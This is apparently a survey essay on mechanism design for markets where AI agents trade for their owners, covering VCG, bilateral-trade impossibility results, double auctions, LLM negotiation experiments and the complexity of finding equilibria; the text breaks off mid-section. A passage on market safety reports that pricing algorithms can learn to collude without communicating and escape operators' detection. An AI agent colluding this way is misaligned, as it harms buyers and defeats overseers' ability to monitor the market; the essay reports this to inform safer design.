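# Algorithmic Mechanism Design for Markets of AI Agents under Computational Limits

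## What a market's rules must achieve and what computation limits

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for auctions, exchanges and other joint decisions so that self-interested participants still reach a good result. Parkes (2008), in *Computational Mechanism Design*, calls it "inverse game theory" because it starts from the result and works back to the rules, whereas game theory usually takes the rules as given and works out how people will play. The algorithmic branch adds a requirement from computer science that the market's computers can carry out the rules, and participants can play well under them, with a realistic amount of calculation and messaging.

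Here, an agent is an AI system that bids, trades or negotiates for a person or firm, called its owner. Older papers often use "agent" for the self-interested party itself. The operator runs the market and applies the rules. A mechanism is the set of rules that turns participants' messages into payments and an allocation, which specifies who gets what. An owner's valuation lists what each possible bundle of goods is worth to that owner in money, and at first only the owner's side knows it. Welfare is the sum of the owners' values for what they receive.

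Most of the theory also assumes that an owner's gain is value minus payment. Parkes notes that this leaves out budget limits and any dislike of risk. The omission matters because many owners will give their agents a spending cap.

### Two slots, three agents

Suppose a data centre has two computing slots for sale tomorrow, one in the morning and one in the afternoon. Agent A's owner values the pair at 10 but either slot alone at nothing, because the owner's job needs both. B's owner wants only the morning slot and values it at 6, while C's owner wants only the afternoon slot and values it at 7. The best allocation gives B the morning and C the afternoon, for a welfare of 13, compared with 10 if A gets both.

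Design is needed because the operator does not know these numbers, and bidders may misreport them if asked. If winners pay what they bid, B has an incentive to bid below 6 and C to bid below 7. If B bids 4, C bids 5 and A bids 9.5, A wins the pair and welfare falls by 3.

Game theorists predict play in such a contest by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Pay-your-bid auctions can have equilibria, but playing one requires a bidder to know or assume a lot about its rivals. In Parkes's example, several bidders compete for one item, with private values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each of $n$ bidders offers $(n-1)/n$ of its value, which is half with two bidders and nine tenths with ten. To play this strategy, an agent has to know how many rivals it faces and how their values are spread,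 and it has to trust that they are reasoning the same way.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, removes that burden. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates its parts to between 1961 and 1973. The operator picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, then charges each winner the loss that its presence causes the others. In symbols, with $a^*$ the chosen allocation and $v_j$ the valuation that participant $j$ reports, participant $i$ pays

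$$p_i = \max_a \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a) \; - \; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*).$$

The first term is the best the others could have done without $i$. The second is what they get now.

| Agent | Receives | Others' best total without it | Others' total now | Pays | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| B | morning | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| C | afternoon | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

B cannot do better by lying. It wins if it bids more than 3, because its bid plus C's 7 then exceeds A's 10, and it pays 3 whatever it bid. Bidding 4 or 60 therefore changes nothing, while bidding below 3 means B loses the auction and forgoes a gain of 3. The same is true for C, with a threshold of 4. A could win the pair by bidding more than 13, but it would then pay 13 for something worth 10 to it.

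A general argument shows that an agent cannot gain from any lie under VCG, including odder ones such as B pretending to want both slots. An agent's net gain is its owner's true value for the chosen allocation, plus the others' reported values for that allocation, minus a number that its own report cannot affect. The operator chooses the allocation that maximises the sum of reported values. If the agent reports the truth, this choice also maximises its net gain, so a lie cannot increase it.

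This argument covers one agent lying alone, but not B and C lying together. The operator also collects only 7 here, although A would have paid up to 10 for the pair. VCG is designed to maximize welfare, so an operator who mainly wants revenue may prefer other rules.

### Two strengths of honesty

VCG is dominant-strategy truthful: honest reporting is each agent's best choice however the others behave, even if they behave senselessly. A mechanism is truthful, without the prefix, if honest reporting is best when the others also follow their prescribed strategies, whatever their valuations. (Usage varies. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, the paper that founded the field, reserve "truthful" for the stronger property.)

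Parkes distinguishes the two with an ascending auction in which bidders may jump ahead of the current price. Agent 1's owner values the item at 20 and agent 2's at 15, and the price rises in steps of 1. The prescribed strategy is to accept each new price until it passes the owner's value. If both agents do that, agent 1 wins and has no reason to regret its strategy. But suppose agent 2 follows a crazy plan and bids 10,000 as soon as the price reaches 10. Agent 1 now loses if it bids as prescribed, but it would have won at 16 if it had opened with a jump to that price. So the prescribed strategy is best against sensible opponents but not against every opponent.

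The gap exists only when agents can react to each other's moves. It disappears when each agent submits a single sealed report, because even a senseless report is identical to the honest report of some possible valuation. The gap matters more with software bidders than the textbooks suggest, because an agent that has a bug or that an attacker has manipulated could plausibly submit bids of 10,000.

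The revelation principle states that any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism can also be reached by one in which agents report their valuations honestly, so nothing is lost by studying only mechanisms of that kind. The proof starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium of it, and constructs a new mechanism that collects a valuation from each agent, plays that agent's equilibrium strategy for it in the old mechanism, and hands out the result. In the pay-your-bid auction with two bidders, the new mechanism would take a report of 0.8 and enter a bid of 0.4. An agent that lies to the new mechanism only gets a different strategy played for it in the old one, and since the old strategies were in equilibrium, no different strategy would have helped.

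A designer can therefore consider only honest-reporting mechanisms when searching for the best rules or proving that no suitable rules exist. In an interview with Harvard's engineering school, Parkes remarked that internet advertising comes close to such a mechanism in practice. Advertisers state their budgets and goals, and the platform's algorithms do the rest. However, the theorem assumes that calculation and communication require no resources, and it can mislead designers when they do.

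### Where computation binds

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm practical if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Doubling the input quadruples the work if the time grows with the square of the input, but if the time doubles with every added item, going from 30 items to 60 multiplies the work by about a billion. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for such a problem unless P equals NP, which is an open question. NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases, and many everyday instances are easy.

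The amount of information that participants must send is a separate obstacle, however fast their machines are. Nisan (2014), in a later survey, *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, points out that a full valuation over $m$ different items contains $2^m - 1$ numbers, one for every non-empty bundle. That is 3 numbers for two slots, 1,023 for ten, and more than a billion for thirty. Some valuations are short to state, like A's "the pair, for 10", but a general method must also handle those that are not.

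These burdens fall on different parties. The operator has to compute the outcome, which is easy with two slots, but finding the best division of many items among bidders who want bundles is NP-hard. To set VCG prices, the operator must also solve the problem again with each winner removed, which means solving it three times in total in the slot market. Nisan and Ronen warn that settling for a nearly optimal allocation, the engineer's natural response, usually destroys truthfulness, because the argument for honesty relies on the operator finding the true maximum.

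An agent has to find a strategy, and the computation this takes can be wasted. In Harvard Magazine's *Rationality and Robots*, Parkes describes what happened when search engines first auctioned advertising space and charged advertisers their own bids. Advertisers built robots that bid just enough to hold their place on the page. The robots fell into bidding wars, prices moved in a sawtooth pattern, and the constant adjustments overloaded the search engines' systems. Google then switched to charging the next-highest bid, which made second-guessing rivals less useful, and the cycles settled down.

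Before A can bid 10, someone has to work out what the slots are worth to A's owner, which may mean planning a whole day's jobs with the slots and again without them. The work involved depends on the transaction. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, contrasts a house seller, who cares mainly about price and speed, with a buyer, who weighs commute, schools, layout, safety and resale value. It also notes that the valuation can be wrong either because the owner cannot fully say what they want or because the agent misunderstands what they said.

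The designer also has to find the rules. VCG gives a formula for maximizing welfare, but Parkes reported no known revenue-maximizing auction for the general case in which bidders want bundles. One response is to search for auctions by computer. Novikov describes researchers representing auctions as neural networks and training them to earn revenue while keeping regret low. Regret is how much more an agent would have gained from its best alternative report.

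A market rule that reduces one party's work tends to increase another's. Under VCG, agents don't need to strategise, but the operator must solve hard optimisation problems and the owners must supply complete valuations.

### From internet protocols to agent markets

Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, was early to suggest that game theory's "hyper-rational" view of behavior, long criticized as a description of people, might suit software rather well. Varian also saw a new danger, since an agent must know its owner's limits to be useful and others may extract them. For example, if a selling agent accepts any offer above its owner's minimum price, a buyer can start at zero, raise the offer in small steps, and buy the good for barely more than that minimum.

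Varian answered that privacy matters much less when the mechanism rewards honesty. This is right within one sale but weaker across repeated sales, because past behaviour reveals willingness to pay. An operator who learns today that B values the morning at 6 could set a minimum price just under 6 tomorrow. Varian partly concedes the weakness in a footnote to the same paper.

Nisan and Ronen gave the field its name and formal model in work first presented in 1999. They argued that machines on the internet belong to different owners, who will manipulate a protocol for their own benefit, whereas computer scientists had assumed that machines either follow the protocol or are faulty. Their test case was to divide tasks among $n$ machines so that the last one finishes as early as possible, when only each machine's owner knows how fast it is. Their mechanism gave each task to the fastest machine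 and paid its owner according to the second-best time. This mechanism is truthful, but it can assign all the work to one slightly faster machine and so take up to $n$ times as long as the best schedule. They conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism could guarantee better, and according to Novikov, this was proved in 2023. Requiring truthfulness can therefore make schedules much longer even when computing time is unlimited.

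Parkes's *Five AI Challenges in Strategyproof Computing* moved from single mechanisms to networks of them. Because nobody can run one auction for the whole world, it proposed that many parties run small mechanisms, each dominant-strategy truthful within its own scope, so that users need not model one another. The difficulty arises when a bidder needs items from more than one mechanism. Suppose two operators sell the morning and the afternoon in separate auctions, each charging the second-highest bid. A, which needs both slots, must bid on the morning without knowing whether it will get the afternoon, so honest bidding is not well defined for it. If A splits its 10 into bids of 7 and 3, it beats B in the morning, loses to C in the afternoon, and pays 6 for a slot that is useless to it.

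Parkes (2017), in *On AI, Markets and Machine Learning*, wrote that the "agent-mediated economy" was "almost upon us". Parts of it have since arrived. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX announced a marketplace where AI agents hire one another and settle payments on their own, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Agents that shop for consumers are less established. Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, takes the success of Meta's Muse agent as a sign that consumers want agents to buy for them, while retailers may not want agents on their sites. Renbarger (2026), in *Investors Are Betting on Agents That Shop for You*, found that most of the activity was still in building infrastructure for when people can trust an agent with a credit card.

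*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested language-model agents in markets that pair one side with another, such as workers with employers. Formal mechanisms generally gave more stable and efficient results than free negotiation, and the agents reported their preferences honestly far more often than human subjects had in comparable experiments. However, a mechanism for which honesty is provably optimal did not always produce more honest reports than one without that guarantee. A proof that honesty is optimal is therefore good evidence about how such agents will behave, but the operator still has to check how they actually report.

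### What AI agents change, and what "safely" means

Speed is the most visible change. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make decisions too fast for people to supervise as they happen, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. Agents can also keep many negotiations open for months, whereas a human negotiator wants to finish. An agent's scarce resource, as Shahidi and colleagues observe, is computing power.

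Copying an agent costs almost nothing. This invites congestion, as when automated applications flood an employer, and makes false identities easy to create. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, show that market prices stay sound despite agents' mistakes about their owners' wishes when each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Copies of one model are likely to violate the last two conditions by making the same mistake in the same direction.

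Agents also differ in ability. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and very frequent dealing could widen the gap. This is a strong practical reason to want truthful rules. In the slot market, no strategy gets C's agent the afternoon for less than 4, so an owner with a less capable agent is at no strategic disadvantage to one with a more capable agent. An owner may still lose if the agent has misread what that person or firm wants, because a dominant-strategy truthful mechanism uses the valuation the agent honestly reports, even if it is wrong.

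Perfectly loyal agents would not make a market safe either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents who each serve their owner well can still conflict when their owners' interests diverge. Safety must therefore be a property of the market as well as its agents, and here it means three things.

A market's rules should protect an owner whose agent states its valuation honestly from exploitation by one whose agent schemes, as Varian's selling agent does against the creeping buyer.

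A market's rules should prevent hidden collusion. Hadfield and Koh review evidence from laboratories and real markets that independent pricing algorithms can learn to hold prices above the competitive level. Novikov adds that they do so without communicating, and that classical definitions of resistance to coalitions do not cover this kind of collusion. An operator may therefore be unable to detect it by looking for incriminating messages.

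Finally, the rules should keep failures from spreading. Hammond and colleagues warn that errors tolerable in one system can compound across a network, and that similar agents can fail together. The standard example is the "flash crash" of 2010, which many researchers attribute to automated traders reacting to one another. Tomašev and colleagues fear similar failures in an agent market with open links to the human economy. Partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents, might contain the damage, but a completely sealed market would be useless to the agents' owners.

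## Choosing between negotiation, auctions and exchanges

The protections a designer can offer depend on the form of trade, so the designer chooses the form first. Agents can bargain in pairs until they agree or give up. A seller or the operator can post a price that buyers accept or reject. A single seller can auction goods to several buyers. In an exchange, many buyers and sellers submit bids and asks, and the operator matches them.

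| Form | What an agent must work out | What it reveals | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining in pairs | Its owner's value, the other side's likely limit, when to concede and when to walk away | A little with every offer | One-off deals with many terms |
| Posted price | Whether the good is worth the price | Yes or no | Standard goods whose usual range of values is known |
| One-sided auction | Its owner's value, and rivals' likely bids if winners pay what they bid | A bid | One seller and several interested buyers |
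| Exchange | Its owner's value or cost, and others' likely orders unless the rules are truthful | A bid or an ask | Many traders on both sides of the same good |

An agent has the least to do under a posted price. If B's owner values the morning slot at 6, B accepts any price up to 6, and since B can't change the price, it has no reason to misrepresent that value. The harder task is setting the price without knowing the values. Posted prices also work much less well when a deal covers several goods. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) proves that with $M$ units or $M$ kinds of goods, no truthful two-party mechanism can guarantee more than $1/M$ of the possible gain, even if an outsider fixes the prices. For ten goods that limit is 10%, but it rises to about 34% if the goods are all of one kind and each extra unit is worth less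 than the last.

In an auction, competition among buyers sets the price. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, buyers can do no better than bid their true values, but the seller also has private information and can use it when setting a minimum price. Suppose the item is worth nothing to the seller and the only buyer's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A minimum price of $p$ sells the item with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. A profit-seeking seller therefore turns down half of all worthwhile trades. With five such buyers whose values are independent, the seller's best minimum price is still 1/2, but it prevents a sale only one time in 32.

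### Why some worthwhile two-party trades must fail

With one buyer and one seller there is no competition, and the problem has no complete cure. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller with one item that costs its owner $c$ to give up and a buyer whose owner values it at $v$. Each side knows only its own number. The two numbers are independent, each can fall anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. They proved that no mechanism can then have all of these properties:

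- trade happens exactly when $v$ exceeds $c$;
- honest reporting is an equilibrium;
- each side, knowing its own number, expects not to lose by taking part;
- no outsider puts in money.

The reason is that honesty has to be paid for. A buyer with a value of 0.80 could always act like one with a value of 0.79. It would get the same trades on the same terms, and each trade would be worth 0.01 more to it than to the buyer it imitated. To keep it honest, the rules must leave it at least that much better off. Adding up these small steps gives the least that a buyer with value $v$ must expect to gain. If both numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with value $t$ trades with probability $t$, so

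$$U_B(v) \;\ge\; \int_0^v t\,dt \;=\; \frac{v^2}{2}.$$

Averaged over all buyers, this comes to 1/6. The same argument for the seller gives $(1-c)^2/2$, which also averages 1/6. The two sides must therefore receive at least 1/3 in total, on average, to report honestly, but trading creates an average gain of only 1/6. An outside party would have to supply the other 1/6. VCG runs exactly this deficit. It charges the buyer $c$ and pays the seller $v$, so each side receives the full gain from trade and the operator covers the difference.

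Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, sorts market designs by the property they give up. VCG gives up budget balance, so it needs a subsidy, and some schemes give up voluntary participation. Aldridge also lists giving up truthfulness to keep the other three, but the revelation principle rules that out, since a truthful mechanism could match any result that strategic bidding achieved.

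The option that usually remains is to give up some trades. For the evenly spread case, Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best any rules can do is to allow a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. A simple game reaches this limit. Both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. In equilibrium the seller asks $\tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$ and the buyer bids $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$. A seller with a cost of 0.30 then asks 0.45 and a buyer with a value of 0.50 bids about 0.42, so they don't trade, although a trade would have created a gain of 0.20.

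The average gain follows from the gap $g = v - c$, whose density is $1-g$ when it is positive:

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} g(1-g)\,dg = \frac{9}{64}, \qquad \int_{0}^{1} g(1-g)\,dg = \frac{1}{6}.$$

The best equilibrium therefore captures about 84% of the possible gain. Only 9 in 16 worthwhile trades go ahead, but the ones that fail are the least valuable. No conversation between the agents can improve on this if both play optimally.

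A posted price of 1/2 does surprisingly well by comparison, capturing 1/8, or 75% of the possible gain, without either agent having to know how the other's values are distributed. Letting the seller make one take-it-or-leave-it offer also yields 1/8, but the seller keeps two thirds of it. For a single standard item, losing nine percentage points of the possible gain seems reasonable when it means neither agent has to strategize.

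Under other distributions, the share of the possible gain from trade that is secured can be smaller. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that if the buyer's median value is above the seller's median cost, any price between the two medians secures at least half of the possible gain. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best mechanism for a given pair of distributions always secures at least half, and that no larger fraction holds for every pair.

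McAfee notes that efficient trade may be possible despite the theorem when the good is divisible or when the two sides' values are correlated. With correlated values, the operator can use one side's information to limit what the other gains from its private information. For a market designer, though, having more traders is the most important remedy.

### How an exchange recovers most of the loss

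*A dominant strategy double auction* (McAfee, 1992) presents an exchange that gives up at most one trade, the least valuable. Suppose four buyers and four sellers each want to trade one unit of the same good. The operator ranks buyers from the highest value down and sellers from the lowest cost up.

| Rank | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain if they trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
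| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | −6 |

Three trades are worthwhile, for a total gain of 13. The operator first tries to set a price from the fourth pair, who will not trade anyway. Their midpoint is (1 + 7)/2 = 4. That price would work if it lay between the third seller's 5 and the third buyer's 6, but it does not, since the third seller would lose by accepting it. So the operator cancels the third trade and uses that pair's numbers as prices. The buyers at 10 and 8 each pay 6, and the sellers at 2 and 4 each receive 5. The gain is 12 of the possible 13. (Had the fourth buyer's value been 4 instead of 1, the midpoint would have been 5.5 and all three trades would have gone through at that price.)

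Honesty is a dominant strategy because an agent that trades never sets its own price. The buyer at 10 pays 6 whether it bids 7 or 70, and loses the trade if it bids below 6. The excluded buyer at 6 can trade only by bidding more than 8, and would then pay 8 for an item worth 6 to it. If the excluded seller at 5 asks 3, the fourth pair's midpoint of 4 becomes acceptable, and the seller trades at a loss of 1. The guarantee covers only an agent's own gain, so the excluded buyer could still bid 7.90 and make its two rivals pay that much, at no cost to itself.

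In general, the exchange keeps at least $1 - 1/k$ of the possible gain, where $k$ is the number of worthwhile trades. The loss is therefore at most 5% with twenty such trades, but with only one the guarantee is zero and the two-party problem returns. An operator who cannot predict turnout might use the mechanisms in *The Best of Both Worlds* (Babaioff, Cai and colleagues, 2018), which secure a fixed fraction of the best achievable gain on average in any market and approach full efficiency as the market grows. However, honesty is then each trader's best strategy only if the others are honest too.

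In the example, the operator takes in 12, pays out 10 and keeps 2. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016) point out in *SBBA* that the operator can end up with nearly all the gain. This happens when the marginal buyer's value is close to the highest and the marginal seller's cost is close to the lowest, so buyers pay almost their full value and sellers receive barely more than their cost. Their alternative uses one price for everybody and leaves out one seller by lottery. Here the price would be 6, and two of the three cheapest sellers, drawn at random, would serve the buyers with values of 10 and 8. The expected total gain falls to about 10.7, but the traders keep all of it, whereas they keep 10 under McAfee's rule.

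Most real exchanges are not truthful. They match orders as they arrive or clear them in batches, and traders can gain by holding back. Even so, they tend to work well. Aldridge recounts a 1993 experiment in which Gode and Sunder let computer programs bid at random, except that they could not trade at a loss. The market came close to the efficiency of human traders, but it did not when the restriction was removed. The rules of an exchange can evidently make up for much of the bidders' lack of intelligence in producing a high total gain, though not necessarily in how that gain is divided.

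### What happens when AI agents bargain

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested open negotiation with people's real belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each employee's answers became the instructions for an agent that traded on Slack. Software called on the agents in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal, and the owners could not step in.

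Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only run A was real, and participants learned this only after answering a survey about all four. The agents in run A closed 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, worth a little over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and swapped them.

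The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference between the models at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
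| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with deals (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median item sold for $12, so a weaker agent cost its owner about a fifth of a typical price, whether it was buying or selling. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

The owners hardly seemed to notice the difference. On a fairness scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but with so few people, a real preference could also go undetected, so this is weak evidence that owners cannot tell. Asking for hard bargaining made little difference. Sellers who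 asked for it got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews.

The sample limits what one can conclude. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models, and they traded cheap items with colleagues using money they had been given. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The price comparison covers only completed deals, and Anthropic concedes that Opus agents may have found better opportunities. Prices also show who got the gain but not whether the trade was a good idea. For example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had.

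Project Deal also had Claude negotiate only with Claude. When other companies' models are in the market, the stronger agent does not reliably win. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over quantity and payment for up to ten rounds, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain, but they took about three rounds, compared with an average of 1.25 under ideal play.

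More capable models captured more of the possible gain, with the strongest tier reaching 98.9% and the weakest 91.0%. But how buyer and seller split the gain depended more on which company had made the model than on its capability. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer took an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model, though highly capable, kept only 27% as a seller facing the other companies' best models.

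The number in the prompt that set how patient each agent should be influenced the division most. This seems at odds with Anthropic's finding that instructions barely mattered. The results may differ because Liang and Xu gave both sides exact figures for each other's patience, while Anthropic's participants told their agents what manner to speak in.

Some agents also agreed to deals that no owner would want. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest tier accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the strongest in none. A tougher opponent makes such mistakes more likely. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) staged 15,000 negotiations among five models. In a third of them, no price could suit both sides. As the buyer in these cases, OpenAI's o3 got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss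 11.5% of the time, but never got a copy of itself to do so. In the consumer bargaining of *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), some buying agents told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the list price. All these models are now behind the frontier, and the best current ones probably make fewer such errors. But many owners will still use small, cheap models, and those agents will face strong ones.

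The high agreement rates don't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which concerns agents that play their best strategies under particular kinds of uncertainty. Better bargaining may even lead to fewer deals. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly as a seller and took 72.6% of the gain when it sold, but it closed sales at the lowest rate.

### Open negotiation against a central mechanism

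Negotiation can settle terms that a bid form doesn't anticipate. In Project Deal, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a free day with another's dog, and supply contracts involve quantities, dates and penalties that the parties may only discover as they talk. Choosing negotiation for such deals sacrifices less than it might seem, because truthful mechanisms offer poor guarantees when several goods are involved. Negotiation also needs no operator who sees every bid and could exploit what it learns. Agents make haggling take less effort, although Shahidi and colleagues expect congestion and deliberately confusing prices to offset some of the savings. With only one buyer and one seller, a central mechanism faces the same 84% ceiling on gains as bargaining, though it can spare the agents from having to strategize.

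The strongest argument for a central mechanism is that it protects the weaker agent. Under McAfee's rule, a Haiku agent and an Opus agent that both bid honestly pay the same price, and no opponent can persuade either to accept a worse one. Negotiation offers no such protection, even when agents use standard communication protocols. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) observe that the two main protocols, MCP and A2A, govern how messages travel but don't ensure that the resulting deal is efficient or safe from manipulation.

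Not every agent bids honestly, however. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a small auction in which honest bidding is optimal. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while another bid close to its value but matched it exactly only 3.3% of the time. The item still went to the right bidder every time, so these errors did little harm, but they could change the winner in a closer contest.

For a standard good with at least a handful of traders on each side, an exchange is the better choice, because it loses little value and an owner's result does not depend on how well the agent haggles. Negotiation suits goods whose terms vary from deal to deal, and the operator can still add some protection. Bergemann and colleagues had agents make binding offers through a separate channel from their conversation, so that software could tell an offer from a remark. A program can then block any offer that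 breaks the owner's limit, much like the restriction on Gode and Sunder's random traders. Liang and Xu consider such an automatic check essential for weaker models.

Such a check stops outright losses but not bad bargains. Market rules could also require each seller to post a price that any agent may accept without haggling. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models bought stock from suppliers over a simulated year. The best bargainer kept 81% of the gap between the top of the bargaining range and the supplier's lowest acceptable price, the worst kept 60%, and accepting the first quote would have kept 50%. A posted price would similarly limit what a poor negotiator can lose, provided competition or the operator keeps sellers from setting it too high.

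## Predicting how agents will play when equilibria are hard to find

Some of the results so far hold only in equilibrium. The midpoint game between one buyer and one seller captures 84% of the possible gain if both sides shade their offers by exactly the right amounts. A pay-your-bid auction picks the bidder with the highest value if every bidder offers the same fraction of its value. But the rules don't make agents do either, and the 84% figure doesn't apply if they bid differently.

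Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) argue in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that an equilibrium is a believable prediction only if someone can compute it in a reasonable time. If the fastest computers would need lifetimes of the universe to find it, a group of bidders is unlikely to reach it by accident. The paper then gives strong evidence that Nash equilibria cannot, in general, be computed in a reasonable time.

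An equilibrium may require players to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to some reply, so both players must pick each action with probability one third. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may randomise. With three or more players, the probabilities can be irrational, so no computer can write them out in full. Computer scientists therefore usually look for an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, in which no player can raise its expected payoff by more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own strategy. They scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is 1% of the payoff range.

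### Why finding an equilibrium is like following a line

NP-hardness doesn't suit the problem of finding an equilibrium well, because the standard NP-hard problems are hard due to the possibility that no solution exists, whereas every game has an equilibrium. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, though. For finding any equilibrium, a better fit is PPAD, a class of problems that Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994.

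In one search problem, a huge set of numbered points has arrows between some of them. Each point has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. The solver receives one point that has an arrow out and none in. The line that starts there can't run back into itself, and the set is finite, so the line must stop somewhere. The task is to find an end other than the starting point. The solver has only two short programs, one that computes the next point and one that computes the previous point. If each point's number has 100 bits, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ points, and a computer that follows a billion arrows a second could need 40 trillion years to reach the end.

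PPAD consists of all the search problems that a computer can quickly convert into this puzzle. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if a computer can also quickly convert the puzzle into it, which makes it as hard as anything in PPAD. Daskalakis and his co-authors proved that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

The reduction from a game to a line starts from Nash's proof. Nash defined a function that shifts each player's probabilities towards actions with higher payoffs, so a point that the function does not move is an equilibrium. In two dimensions, one can cut the space of strategies into tiny triangles and give each corner one of three colours according to the direction of the shift. If a triangle has all three colours, the function moves its corners in conflicting directions, so it must lie close to an equilibrium. A solver can walk from triangle to triangle by crossing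 only edges with one red and one yellow corner. No triangle has more than two such edges, so the walk never branches, and it ends in a triangle with all three colours.

Converting a line into a game establishes hardness by encoding arithmetic in the players' equilibrium probabilities. For example, suppose players $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$ each choose between "stop" and "go", and go with probabilities $X$, $Y$, $Z$ and $W$. Player $w$ earns $X \cdot Y$ for stopping and $Z$ for going, while player $z$ earns money by doing the opposite of $w$. If $Z$ were above $X \cdot Y$, $w$ would go and $z$ would stop, so $Z$ would be 0. If $Z$ were below $X \cdot Y$, $w$ would stop and $z$ would go, so $Z$ would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so $Z = X \cdot Y$ in every equilibrium.

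Other payoffs make players add or compare numbers, and enough such players together can run the two programs that define a line. The proof arranges the payoffs so that any equilibrium encodes an end of the line. It then replaces these players with three, each of whom acts for many of the original ones. A side game resembling rock-paper-scissors forces each of the three to divide its play equally among the players it represents.

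Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players within months, which surprised the field because two-player equilibria never need irrational numbers. With Shang-Hua Teng, they also proved it for much larger errors, which shrink polynomially as the game grows rather than exponentially as in the original proof.

None of this proves that equilibria are hard to find. PPAD lies between P, the problems solvable in polynomial time, and NP, those whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Its problems could all turn out to be solvable in polynomial time even if P and NP differ. The evidence for hardness is that decades of attempts have produced no fast general method, and that such a method would have to find the end of exponentially long lines without following them step by step.

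### Prices and auctions are hard too

An operator may hope to avoid games by posting the right prices. In a Fisher market, buyers spend fixed budgets on divisible goods and have no other use for the money. For example, a company might give each research team the same number of tokens to spend on tomorrow's processor time, memory and bandwidth. Prices are in equilibrium when each team buys the best bundle it can with its tokens and these purchases exactly use up the supply.

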